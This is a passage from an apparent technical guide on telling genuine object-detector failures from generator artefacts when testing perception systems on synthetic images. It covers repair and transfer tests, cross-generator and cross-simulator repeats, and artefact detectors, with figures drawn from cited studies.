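In *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, Xu, Souly and Brahma used a GAN to translate whole day photographs into night and back into day. They made these images to train a detector, but the images would also work as a sham edit, since they show the original scene after two passes through the generator. However, the GAN is trained to recover the original, so the final day image may contain fewer artefacts than the intermediate night image.

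### Repairing the suspect region

In a repair test, engineers mark the suspected artefact in the failing image, remove it with the smallest change that works, check that the pedestrian still looks the same, and run the detector again. They can remove a grid by filtering out its frequency, and a seam around an inpainted region by smoothing the transition. If a contact shadow is missing, they have to paint it in.

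If the detector now finds the pedestrian, the failure depended on something that the repair changed, which may not be the artefact. A model asked to repaint a coat without the grid may also make it slightly lighter, and the lighter coat could explain the recovery. If the failure is fragile, as adversarial patterns often are, almost any disturbance may be enough to end it. Engineers can check for this by applying the same repair to a part of the image that has no artefact. If the detector recovers then too, the original recovery isn't evidence that the grid caused the failure. They should also record the detector's confidence before and after the repair, because a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 and one from 0.1 to 0.9 both turn a miss into a detection at a threshold of 0.5.

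If the detector still misses the pedestrian after a repair, the repair may have introduced a problem of its own. *REVIVE* (2026) tested repairs on camera images damaged by vandalism rather than by generator artefacts. The YOLOv8 detector found 58.8% of the objects without repair, 96.7% when the repair method had an aligned reference image, and 21.4% after simple filtering. A generated scene has no reference image, so a repair model can only estimate what belongs in the damaged region. Before ruling out the artefact because a repair did not help, engineers should test the same repair on images in which the detector already finds the pedestrian.

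*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* provides indirect evidence about repairs, because it used repaired images for training, not testing. The researchers used the image editor Flux.2 to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles, then trained a detector on a mix of 75% photographs and 25% edited images. They tested it on photographs of vehicles with real camouflage. The edits often looked sharper than the rest of the image, so they tried blurring the edits and, separately, refining them with a second diffusion model. They also tried removing the images with visible faults, about 10% of the total. The table shows the mean average precision and standard deviation over three training runs.

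| Edited images in training | Score on real camouflage |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 ± 1.8 |
| As generated | 61.4 ± 5.2 |
| Blurred | 59.5 ± 3.1 |
| Refined by a second diffusion model | 54.9 ± 4.2 |
| Faulty images removed | 58.4 ± 3.2 |

No treatment helped, and with only three runs each, the differences could be due to chance. The effect of refinement is clearer in the mixture with 50% edited images, where it lowered the score from 55.5 to 43.1. The researchers saw no difference between the images before and after refinement, so looking at a repaired image cannot establish that the repair left the important features unchanged. The study used one detector design and measured what a detector learns from faulty images. A fault could be harmful in training without causing a miss in a test image, or cause a miss without being harmful in training.

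### Copying the artefact into a photograph

Repair shows whether a failure depends on an artefact, and transfer shows whether the artefact can cause a failure in a different, real image. Let g be the failing image, g′ its repaired version and x a photograph in which the detector finds a pedestrian of similar size. Engineers subtract the repaired version from the failing one and add the difference to the photograph:

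$$x'=x+\beta\,(g-g')$$

The difference must overlap the pedestrian in the photograph, and β sets its strength. At β = 1, the artefact is as strong as in the failing image. If the detector misses the pedestrian at this strength, the artefact can cause misses in real scenes. A miss that occurs only at β = 3 is weak evidence, because the original artefact was only a third as strong.

If the detector still finds the pedestrian after engineers add the artefact to a real photograph, its confidence on that photograph may have started far above the threshold. Engineers should therefore choose photographs on which the detector is about as confident as on the repaired image. The difference between the original and repaired images can also contain more than the artefact. If the repair lightened the coat, adding the difference to the photograph darkens the real pedestrian's coat. Engineers can check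 for this by viewing the difference as an image, which should show no outline of a coat if it contains only the grid.

Engineers can also transfer the suspected scene condition, instead of the artefact, to real photographs. After finding that occlusion affected detection in generated scenes, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of photographs and slid one in front of another. The effect of occlusion in these composites closely followed that in the generated scenes, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order throughout. A similar effect in images made of real pixels makes it less likely that the generator caused the finding. However, the composites still have cut edges, and the method works only for conditions that engineers can create by moving an object, which rules out changes such as noon to dusk.

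### Real and rendered images from the same viewpoint

Comparing a generated test set with an unrelated set of photographs does not isolate the artefacts. Xu and colleagues compared 149 real night images with 149 night images made from day photographs. The detector's overall scores were similar, at 0.205 on the real images and 0.188 on the generated ones, but its scores for cars were 0.189 and 0.392. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to the objects in the images, since the real set contained about twice as many cars.

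Some renderers allow a direct comparison between a photograph and a rendering of the same view. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a model trained on recordings of one scene that can render the scene from new positions. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) trained one on driving recordings but held back some of the frames. They then rendered those views and ran three detectors on both the photographs and the renderings.

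They also measured agreement by scoring the detections on the renderings against those on the photographs, then the reverse, and averaging the two scores. Unlike a comparison of totals, this shows whether a detector makes the same mistakes on both. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) applies the same idea to single objects, each of which should be as hard to detect in the synthetic image as in the photograph.

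| Detector | Photographs | Renderings | Agreement | Renderings, after training with blur and noise | Renderings, after training with imitated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 20.4 | 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 33.0 |

All figures except those in the agreement column are mean average precision in percent. Because the photographs and renderings show the same scenes, the losses in the third column come from the rendering. FCOS3D lost more than half its score and BEVFormer about a quarter, so engineers cannot use a loss measured with one detector to correct the results of another.

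The last two columns come from an experiment similar to transfer. Lindström and colleagues trained a second network to add the renderer's typical faults to ordinary photographs, then trained the detectors further on the altered photographs. For comparison, they trained the detectors on photographs with added blur, noise and colour changes. Blur and noise did not help FCOS3D with renderings, but the imitated faults raised its score on renderings from 13.5 to 24.5 and left its score on photographs about the same. Its failures therefore seem to come from the renderer's particular faults rather than from a general loss of quality, although a different amount of blur or noise might have helped more.

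The detector's training data also affects the comparison. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), a detector trained on photographs of traffic cones performed almost the same on real and simulated cones, while one trained on simulated cones showed a larger difference. The study also compares real images with other real images, which is a useful baseline when the camera positions in a pair do not match exactly, because a small shift can change a detector's result even between two photographs.

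Engineers can also replace a single object in a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. Yang, Manivasagam and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Objects in-the-wild for Realistic Sensor Simulation*, replaced real vehicles with rendered versions and measured how well the detector's boxes on the two images overlapped. The average overlap was 95% with their own renderer and 85% with the weakest of the four others. The test used only ten vehicles, which is too few to show much about rare failures, and pedestrians are harder to render than cars. Lindström and colleagues' renderer treats every moving object as rigid, which does not suit a walking person. They also excluded night scenes because the renderer could not handle lens flare.

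Paired comparisons also require a photograph of the scene, and engineers usually have none for the scenes they want to generate. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual camera two metres sideways, to a position with no matching photographs, BEVFormer's score on the renderings fell from 32.3 to 26.9, even after training with imitated faults. The renderings were worse, but hidden objects or an unfamiliar viewpoint could also have lowered the score, and they could not fully separate these causes.

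## Repeating the failure with other generators and detectors

Engineers who have no photograph of a scene can still investigate a misdetection in a synthetic image of it. They can generate the image again from the same description with a different random seed, give the description to a different generator, or run a different detector on the original image. Each test rules out some causes of the misdetection but not others.

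### New seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a generator's random choices, including the noise from which a diffusion model starts. With a new seed, the same description produces a different pedestrian on a different street. If the detector missed the first pedestrian because of a chance glitch, such as a leg that merged into the kerb, the miss will rarely happen again. A glitch that appears in 2% of images has a 0.04% chance of appearing in both of two new images. The original failing image does not count as a repeat, because the search selected it for failing.

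Testing with new seeds does not rule out a fault that the generator produces every time. If the decoder leaves a grid on all dark fabric, the detector may miss the pedestrian with every seed because of the grid, and the failure is still spurious.

Engineers also need to know which parts of the image the new seed changes. SCROD, the pipeline that Boreiko and colleagues built to test car detectors, cuts a car out of a photograph, recolours it, and uses one model to draw it from a new angle and another to paint the surroundings. In their tests with realistic backgrounds, they kept one seed for the car and used 16 for the surroundings. The FCOS detector labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images. The error therefore did not depend on the particular background, but it could have come from a flaw in the generated car, which was the same in every image.

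When Boreiko and colleagues rotated the coupe by 10 degrees, FCOS recognised it as a car in all 16 images. They take this as a sign that such errors occur only under narrow conditions. A real weakness in the detector could be that narrow, but the rotation model also redrew the car, which could have removed a flaw in the original image. Generating the coupe at the original angle with new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

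In another of their scenes, FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a beach as a bus in all 16 images, and enlarging the SUV corrected the label in 13. Resizing the car does not require redrawing it, so a flaw in its shape is a less likely explanation here. A fine pattern on the car could still matter, because shrinking an image changes such patterns.

### A second generator

Repeating the test with a second generator rules out faults that only the first generator has. However, two generators may share faults if they use the same autoencoder, have similar architectures or were trained on overlapping data.

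A shared autoencoder is easy to overlook when choosing a second generator. In SCROD, the models that rotate the car, enlarge it and paint the surroundings all derive from Stable Diffusion. Replacing one of them with another Stable Diffusion model may keep the same decoder and therefore the same grid artefact. Generators with different decoders can still both lose detail on a distant pedestrian if they compress the image by the same amount. A generator without a latent autoencoder, or a conventional driving simulator, is a more independent second source.

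Shared training data can give two generators the same biases. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found that 9 of 100 generated crayfish were blue, although about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue in nature. They point out that such models reflect the images and captions on the web, so another generator trained on web images may well overproduce blue crayfish too. If a classifier fails on blue crayfish, the failure will recur with both generators, but its failure rate on generated crayfish will be a poor estimate of its failure rate on real ones.

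### Why the scene needs a description

Engineers can give the prompt "a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses wet asphalt at dusk" to any text-to-image model, but a latent code has meaning only in the generator it belongs to, because training determines what each number in the code does. The 40th number may darken the coat in one generator, but turn the head or have no visible effect in another. The codes may also differ in length.

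To repeat a failure that a latent search has found, engineers first have to turn the image into a description. A captioning model can do this, but its caption may leave out the cause of the failure. In an example from Wiles and colleagues, a classifier mistook a crayfish for a chainlink fence. The caption mentioned the animal's colour, its two antennae and the direction it faced, but the researchers found this too little to reconstruct the image. If a failure disappears when a second generator works from the caption, either the first generator caused it or the caption omitted something important.

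A numerical description preserves more information. SCROD records the car's type, colour, angle and size, and Boreiko and colleagues added the positions of two cars on a road plan in their 2024 follow-up. A second generator that accepts such a plan can place the cars where the first one did. If engineers also pass on pixels, such as the cut-out car, they pass on any artefacts in those pixels.

### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

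Wiles and colleagues carried out a cross-generator check on image classifiers. They used Google's text-to-image model Imagen to generate pictures of a class, such as "fly", and collected the ones that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. A captioning model described these pictures, and Imagen generated new ones from the captions. Wiles and colleagues kept a caption z for class y if the classifier f failed more often with it than without it:

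$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z,y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

This procedure already checks whether a failure depends on the seed, because the caption has to cause failures in new pictures. The classifier labelled 0.0014% of plain fly pictures as bees, but 0.72% when the caption put the fly on a flower. Adding a net to the crayfish caption raised the share of pictures labelled as a chainlink fence from 0.00047% to 1.73%.

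They then generated 30 pictures per prompt with DALL-E 2 and with Stable Diffusion, and downloaded 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the flower or net had no effect.

| Source of the 30 pictures | Fly, then fly on a flower | p | Crayfish, then crayfish in a net | p |
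|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, labelled as bee or fence | 0, then 9 | 0.002 | 0, then 4 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion, failures | 1, then 2 | 1.0 | 4, then 16 | 0.002 |
| Google Image Search, labelled as bee or fence | 0, then 2 | 0.49 | 0, then 4 | 0.11 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures generalise across generators and to real photographs, but each generator gives clear support for one of the two failures and little for the other. The Stable Diffusion figures are also harder to interpret because the paper does not report which wrong class the classifier chose.

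The photographs are only suggestive. Neither result on its own would be surprising if the flower and the net had no effect, although together they give a p-value of about 0.03. If one group of 30 photographs has no failures, the other group of 30 needs at least six failures for a p-value below 0.05. At the observed rate of 2 in 30, getting six bee errors would take about 90 photographs of flies on flowers.

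### Wrong objects in the pictures

A generator asked for a fly on a flower may produce a bee, since bees often appear on flowers, and the label would then be wrong. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 Imagen pictures, ten for each of 200 classes. They found that 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects. The relevant figure is 1.45%, because the pipeline ignores confusions within a family.

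This rate of 1.45% is twice the 0.72% of flies on flowers that the classifier called bees, and three times the 0.48% of plain flies on which it failed in any way, so wrong objects could account for either figure. But 1.45% is an average over many classes, including porcupine, which Imagen consistently got wrong, and the rate for flies may be much lower. The rate may be higher for prompts with added context. For example, given a prompt for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen generated the lemon but no visible salt shaker.

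Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test with ViT-B/8, a more accurate classifier, which labelled only 0.0027% of the flies on flowers as bees. If Imagen had generated bees in 0.72% of these pictures, ViT-B/8 should have recognised most of them. Most of the ResNet-50's bee errors are therefore probably real errors on pictures of flies, though an artefact that affects ResNet-50 but not ViT-B/8 could still have caused them.

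Wrong objects are unlikely to explain the DALL-E 2 result, because 30% (9 of 30) would be a high rate for that mistake, although DALL-E 2 may make it more often than Imagen. The ResNet-50 also failed to recognise 12 of the 30 plain flies from DALL-E 2, so either the classifier or the pictures had problems even without the flower.

### A larger check on photographs

Wiles and colleagues ran their search on 36 more pairs of classes, downloaded 100 photographs for each prompt, and tested the photographs with five ResNet-50 networks. For six pairs, at least some photographs produced the predicted confusion. The clearest case was a robin mistaken for a hummingbird, which is very probably a genuine failure. The error rate on photographs was 1.1% for robins in general and 10.3% for flying robins, compared with 7.35% on Imagen's images of flying robins.

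For the other 30 pairs, none of the photographs produced the predicted confusion, with or without the added detail. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is plausible for pairs with a low error rate on generated pictures, but not for all 30. Nine of the 36 pairs had an error rate of at least 12.5% on generated pictures, and six of these nine had no errors on photographs. At a true rate of 12.5%, the chance of no errors in 100 photographs is about two in a million.

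The most extreme case is a white envelope with a red dot. The ResNet-50 classified it as a ping-pong ball in 75% of the generated pictures, but none of the five networks did so on the photographs. The search engine may have returned envelopes without a red dot, in which case the photographs did not test the failure. Imagen may also have generated envelopes that look unlike real ones. Finding out would require looking at both sets of pictures, which is advisable for any cross-check that relies on a search query.

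Generated pictures can also hide failures. The ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the fly photographs in the ImageNet test set but on only 0.48% of Imagen's plain flies. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen produces more typical examples of each class. If a second generator also produces mostly typical scenes, its images may lack the unusual feature that caused a genuine failure.

### What a second detector shows

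Boreiko and colleagues use a different argument to rule out artefacts in SCROD. They ran several detectors on the same images and found errors that occurred mainly with one detector. They think this indicates that the generation process did not cause the errors, presumably because a faulty image should mislead the other detectors too.

The argument assumes that detectors respond similarly to artefacts, but the detectors that Lindström and colleagues tested lost very different shares of their scores on the same renderings. Suppose two detectors both find a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.7 in a clean image, and a grid artefact lowers the first detector's confidence to 0.4 and the second's to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the grid causes the first detector to miss the pedestrian, while the second still finds it.

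Whether an error in only one detector is evidence for or against an artefact depends on two probabilities. Let q_a be the probability that a second detector also fails if an artefact caused the first failure, and q_g the same probability for a genuine failure. If the second detector succeeds, the odds that an artefact was the cause change by the factor

$$\frac{1-q_a}{1-q_g}$$

With q_a = 0.8 and q_g = 0.5, the factor is 0.4, so an artefact becomes less likely, as Boreiko and colleagues argue. With q_a = 0.4 and q_g = 0.5, the factor is 1.2, so an artefact becomes slightly more likely. Engineers can estimate q_a by copying known artefacts into photographs and running both detectors on the edited photographs.

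The SCROD results also include errors that several detectors share. The table shows percentage error rates for cars on plain backgrounds, where the researchers did vary the seed for the car. They chose these combinations to highlight errors specific to one detector.

| Car, angle and background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car, −90°, blue | 98 | 90 | 96 | 94 | 83 |
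| Sports car, −50°, grey | 70 | 50 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Yellow sports car, 0°, grey | 94 | 31 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pink smart car, −90°, any colour | 100 | 100 | 55 | 19 | 38 |
| Sedan, 0°, blue | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sedan fits the description well. On the black sports car, all five detectors fail at least 83% of the time, so by the researchers' own argument the generator may be at fault. The detectors' most common wrong answers were airplane, mouse (twice), kite and giraffe. If the generator had drawn some other recognisable object, the detectors would probably have agreed on what it was. The rotation model may have drawn the car badly from this angle, or the detectors may have mistaken the blue background for sky. In the second case the failures don't come from badly drawn pixels, but the plain blue background still means the image isn't a road scene.

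The 2024 experiments are another sign that detectors respond differently to generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues made nine images of each scene with different seeds and used the median score, so that a few odd images could not decide the result. YOLOv5x6 was the best of their main detectors on ordinary photographs, with a mean average precision of 54.1 compared with 46.7 for Faster R-CNN. On the generated scenes, it did worse than Faster R-CNN, with a score for failing to find a car of 31.5 compared with 11.2. On SCROD's plain backgrounds, YOLOv5x6 again did better, with an average error rate of 7% compared with 27%.

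Boreiko and colleagues see the new ranking as a reason to test detectors on their weakest groups of scenes. The ranking could also arise because YOLOv5x6 is more sensitive to artefacts in the painted surroundings, or because it was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide and the example scenes are at most 512 pixels wide.

Agreement between models does not prove that a failure is genuine. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated pictures on which one ResNet-50 failed. A second ResNet-50, which they had trained with a different random seed, failed on 78% of them, and larger models with more training data failed on 39% to 53%. Either a shared weakness or an artefact to which all the models are sensitive would produce this pattern.

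A second detector is more useful for checking the reference label. If several good detectors find a pedestrian where the label marks one, the image almost certainly shows a pedestrian, and the first detector's miss is a real error on that image. Engineers still have to determine whether an artefact caused the error.

### Evidence from driving simulators

Engineers who test in driving simulators have a similar problem, because a failure may be due to the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) measured how often failures recur in a second simulator. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A search in each simulator produced 400 scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian. They counted a scenario as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect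 the pedestrian.

| Search in | Violations | Recurred in the other simulator | No longer a near miss | Pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 106 | 45 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 24 | 0 |

Most of the PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC did so because the second simulator moved the car or the pedestrian differently, so the two no longer came close. Their disappearance does not show whether the original violations were genuine. Of the 123 PreScan violations that were still near misses in Pro-SiVIC, 78 (63%) recurred. Image generators can cause the same problem by placing the pedestrian further away or in better light. Engineers should check that the second image shows the same scene before they interpret the detector's result.

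Broad patterns can be more stable than single cases. Borg and colleagues looked for conditions that explained the violations in each simulator, and only speed did so in both. Every scenario that the searches found at 72 km/h or more was a violation. Such a rule is a better candidate for a triggering condition than any single scenario because it does not depend on how one simulator moves one pedestrian.

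Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested whether agreement between simulators predicts failures elsewhere. They ran lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators and reported a failure only when both agreed. They compared the results with those from a digital twin, a simulator built to match a particular vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric car. The two simulators together predicted failures in the twin better than either did alone. The twin is also a simulation, so the result supports the method but does not test it on a road.

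Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, included the second simulator in the search itself. Their tool, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car leaves its lane in both. They counted a failure as valid only if the car also failed in all five runs in a third simulator. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator, though the paper's introduction and its summary of results list the last two figures in opposite orders.

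The comparison with single-simulator search favours MultiSim because MultiSim's failures had to recur in only one simulator, while failures from the single-simulator search had to recur in both of the other simulators. If a failure has a 70% chance of recurring in each simulator, independently, it has a 49% chance of recurring in both.

The results also depend on which two simulators show the same failure. For one lane-keeping network, 99% of the failures found in both BeamNG and Donkey recurred in the third simulator, compared with 55% of those found in both BeamNG and Udacity. For another network, the figures were 25% and 80%. Agreement between two image generators may be equally uneven, so engineers should check a sample of the shared failures against a third source before relying on a particular pair.

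The same method could work with image generators if the search varies a description s instead of a latent code. With generators G₁, G₂ and so on, the search would look for

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\;\min_{i}\;L\big(D(G_i(s)),y\big)$$

A scene then gets a high score only if the detector does badly on every generator's version of it. This removes the reward for faults in a single generator, but a scene can still score highly because of faults that all the generators share. The search also has to generate at least two images per scene.

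### How many repeats

Sorokin and colleagues' rule of five failures out of five is strict. A genuine failure may not recur with every seed, because a new seed may put the pedestrian in a slightly lighter coat or on a better-lit stretch of road. The table shows how often a failure meets each rule, given its chance of recurring with each new seed.

| Chance of recurring with a new seed | At least 2 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
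|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 97% | 84% | 17% |

If chance glitches recur 10% of the time and genuine failures 70%, requiring a failure to recur in at least three of five repeats removes 99% of the glitches and loses 16% of the genuine failures. Requiring all five loses 83% of the genuine failures, so three of five is a reasonable rule for a first check. It is still too strict for failures that recur only 30% of the time, and a detector that misses a pedestrian that often is a safety problem.

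Requiring failures to recur with a second generator discards more of the genuine ones. If genuine failures recur 70% of the time with each generator, 70% of them pass the three-of-five rule with both. If they recur only 50% of the time with the second generator, 42% pass both. The simulator results suggest that the loss can be even larger. If all 229 of Borg and colleagues' PreScan violations had been genuine, discarding those that did not recur would have removed 151 of them.

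Engineers should therefore use repetition to decide what to examine first, and not to discard failures:

- If the detector fails on at least three of five new images from each generator, the scene is a strong candidate for a triggering condition.
- If it fails on at least three of five from the first generator but fewer from the second, the first generator is a suspect, and a repair or transfer test should come next.
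- If it fails on fewer than three of five from the first generator, the failure remains undecided. When the scene is dangerous, it deserves more seeds.

Engineers also need images of the same scene at noon to claim that dusk causes the misses. Five misses in five dusk images and none in five noon images give a p-value of 0.008. Three misses at dusk and none at noon give 0.17, which is enough to continue testing but not to name a cause.

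Repeating all 6,600 failures from the earlier example of 100,000 images, using five seeds with each of two generators, would require 66,000 new images. The steps of SCROD take about 50 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, so this would take about 920 hours. Sorokin and colleagues reduced this work by grouping failing roads by curvature and number of turns, and repeating three from each group. If the 6,600 failures formed 200 groups, repeating three from each would require 6,000 new images, or about 83 hours. The groups should reflect features of the scene, such as light, distance and clothing, because three failures picked from a group that mixes dusk and noon could miss one that occurs only at dusk.

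## Artefact detectors and automatic validity checks

Repeating thousands of failures with new seeds and generators can take days of computing. An automatic check takes a few seconds or less per image, so engineers can run it on every failure a search finds. Four kinds of check are in use.

| Check | Input | Computation | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact detector | One image | Compares areas with faults that people marked in training images | A mask, boxes or yes/no | Invisible faults and unfamiliar types of fault |
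| Synthetic-image detector | One image | Measures traces that generators leave | Probability that the image is generated | Whether a trace does any harm |
| Out-of-distribution validator | One image | Measures how well an autoencoder trained on the detector's own training data reproduces the image | Valid or invalid | Familiar details in a meaningless arrangement |
| Task-specific check | An image before and after editing | Compares the shapes that matter for the task, such as the road | A similarity score | Any fault that leaves those shapes alone |

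### Models that mark visible faults

In *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to mark the faulty areas of a generated image. They collected 10,168 images from ten synthesis tasks, including inpainting and text-to-image generation, and had experts mark the pixels that looked wrong. This took about a minute per image, or 170 hours in all. In pictures of whole people, the marks clustered around the head, neck, hands and feet.

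The intersection over union between the model's masks and the experts' marks was 42% on inpainted images and 20% on text-to-image outputs. Results varied more on generators that were not in the training data.

| New generator | Overlap with people's marks | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 46% | 41% |
| BlobGAN | 25% | 33% |
| Diffusion Transformer | 16% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 7% | 11% |
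| Versatile Diffusion | 6% | 22% |

At an overlap of 7%, a mask the same size as the experts' marks shares only about 13% of its area with them. The overlap was this low on Stable Diffusion 2 images, even though the training data included images from version 1.4. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that ten newly labelled images can be enough for fine-tuning. Engineers can therefore adapt the model to their own generator in about an hour, but they should measure the result before relying on it.

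Other artefact detectors look for faults in human bodies, which makes them more relevant to pedestrians. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on five collections of labelled images, along with their own system, which adapts a general vision-language model instead of training a new one. One of the four, MagicAssessor, was also trained on faults in animals and objects. The oldest collection, SynArtifact, dates from February 2024 and distinguishes 13 types of fault. Burgess and colleagues used only its 319 pictures of people.

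The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. An asterisk marks a collection that matches the model's training data. The last row gives the calculated score for a program that flags every image. If a share p of the images is faulty, this program has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 score is 2p/(1+p).

| Artefact detector | AIGC-HA | HAD | AbHuman | MagicBench | SynArtifact |
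|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADM | 0.611 | 0.865* | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.773 |
| AHD | 0.791* | 0.537 | 0.791 | 0.581 | 0.645 |
| DiffDoctor | 0.372 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| MagicAssessor (2025) | 0.702 | 0.814 | 0.738 | 0.754* | 0.778 |
| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| Flag everything | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

About two thirds of the images in these collections are faulty, so a program that flags every image scores nearly as well as ArtifactLens, with an average F1 of 0.807 against 0.817. Burgess and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.755 and a mean recall of 0.906 for ArtifactLens, which implies that it flags roughly 60% of the clean images. An engineer who discarded every test failure on a flagged image would therefore lose many genuine failures.

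The design of ArtifactLens helps explain the false alarms. It crops out each person and queries the vision-language model separately for each type of fault, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg. The prompt contains ten labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the image. A single "yes" for any person flags the whole image. If seven questions each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean picture of one person has about a 30% chance of being flagged.

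ArtifactLens uses Grounding DINO to find the people it crops. Grounding DINO is itself an object detector, so it may miss the same pedestrian as the detector under test. Engineers can avoid this by cropping the area around the reference box instead.

Misshapen vehicles are harder for these tools to detect than misshapen people. ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.403 on faults in object shape, barely above the 0.401 the same model scored without examples.

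### Vision-language models as judges

Engineers can also show a failing image to a vision-language model and ask whether it contains an artefact. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such models on 475 generated images, each with one obvious fault, and 356 ordinary photographs. The models answered four multiple-choice questions about whether there was a fault, which part of the scene it affected, which box contained it and what was wrong.

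| Judge | Faulty images flagged | Photographs passed as clean | All four answers right on a faulty image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every faulty image but also half of the photographs. Even on the faulty images, it got at least one answer wrong almost half the time, so when it answers "yes" it may be reporting a fault that isn't there and missing the real one. The companies have since released newer models, and these figures may not hold for them.

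The invented example from the section on search shows how such error rates affect triage. Suppose engineers discard every failure in it that the judge flags, and that the judge has the same error rates on these images as in the table.

| Judge | Failures left | From artefacts | From triggering conditions | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 825 | 137 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 607 | 432 | 137 | 38 |
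| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 300 | 137 | 128 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 5 | 69 | 19 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves the cleanest set but discards half of the failures the engineers were looking for. Flash Lite loses only 9 of the 137, but more than 40% of what remains is spurious. Either model would be better used to decide which failures to examine first, since a false alarm would then waste time rather than hide a hazard.

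Real results would probably be worse than this calculation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues kept only faults that were obvious and easy to describe, so a faint grid on a coat would not have qualified. A judge may also be more suspicious of clean generated images than of photographs. For 119 of the faulty images, the researchers had the generated original from before they added the fault. When asked about the part, box and description of the absent fault, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose "none of these" all three times on 96% of the photographs but on only 0.8% of these originals. Some originals may contain other faults, but the answer options described specific faults.

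Another test suggests that some answers don't depend on the image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked for the description of the fault without supplying an image and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 always chose that option, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32% of the time and otherwise picked an answer about an image it had not received.

People also disagree about artefacts when the images are not limited to clear cases. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people to look for faulty hands in 600 generated images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.64 between pairs of people. Measured against the image collections' own labels, the majority vote found 62% of the faulty hands, with a precision of 81%. People often disagreed when the fault was small, the area was dark or blurred, or something hid part of the hand. All of these are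 likely with a distant pedestrian at dusk, so a model is not necessarily wrong when its output differs from one person's label on such an image.

### Detectors of synthetic images

A synthetic-image detector estimates whether a generator made an image. Among test images that all come from a generator, a perfect one flags every image, whether the failure is genuine or spurious. A flag therefore changes the odds that an artefact caused the failure by the factor

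$$\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{spurious})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{genuine})}=\frac{1}{1}=1$$

which leaves them where they were. An imperfect synthetic-image detector does produce different scores, but they reflect how strong the generator's traces are, and the earlier section on texture explained why a strong trace need not affect an object detector.

Mapping the areas that reveal an image as generated doesn't solve this problem. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues made such maps for text-to-image pictures with two synthetic-image detectors, the maps overlapped with the experts' marks by only 0.5% and 2.7%, compared with 20% for their own model. Recognising generated images is also much easier than finding faults in them. The version of ArtifactLens that scored 0.403 on misshapen objects scored 0.998 on telling generated images from real ones.

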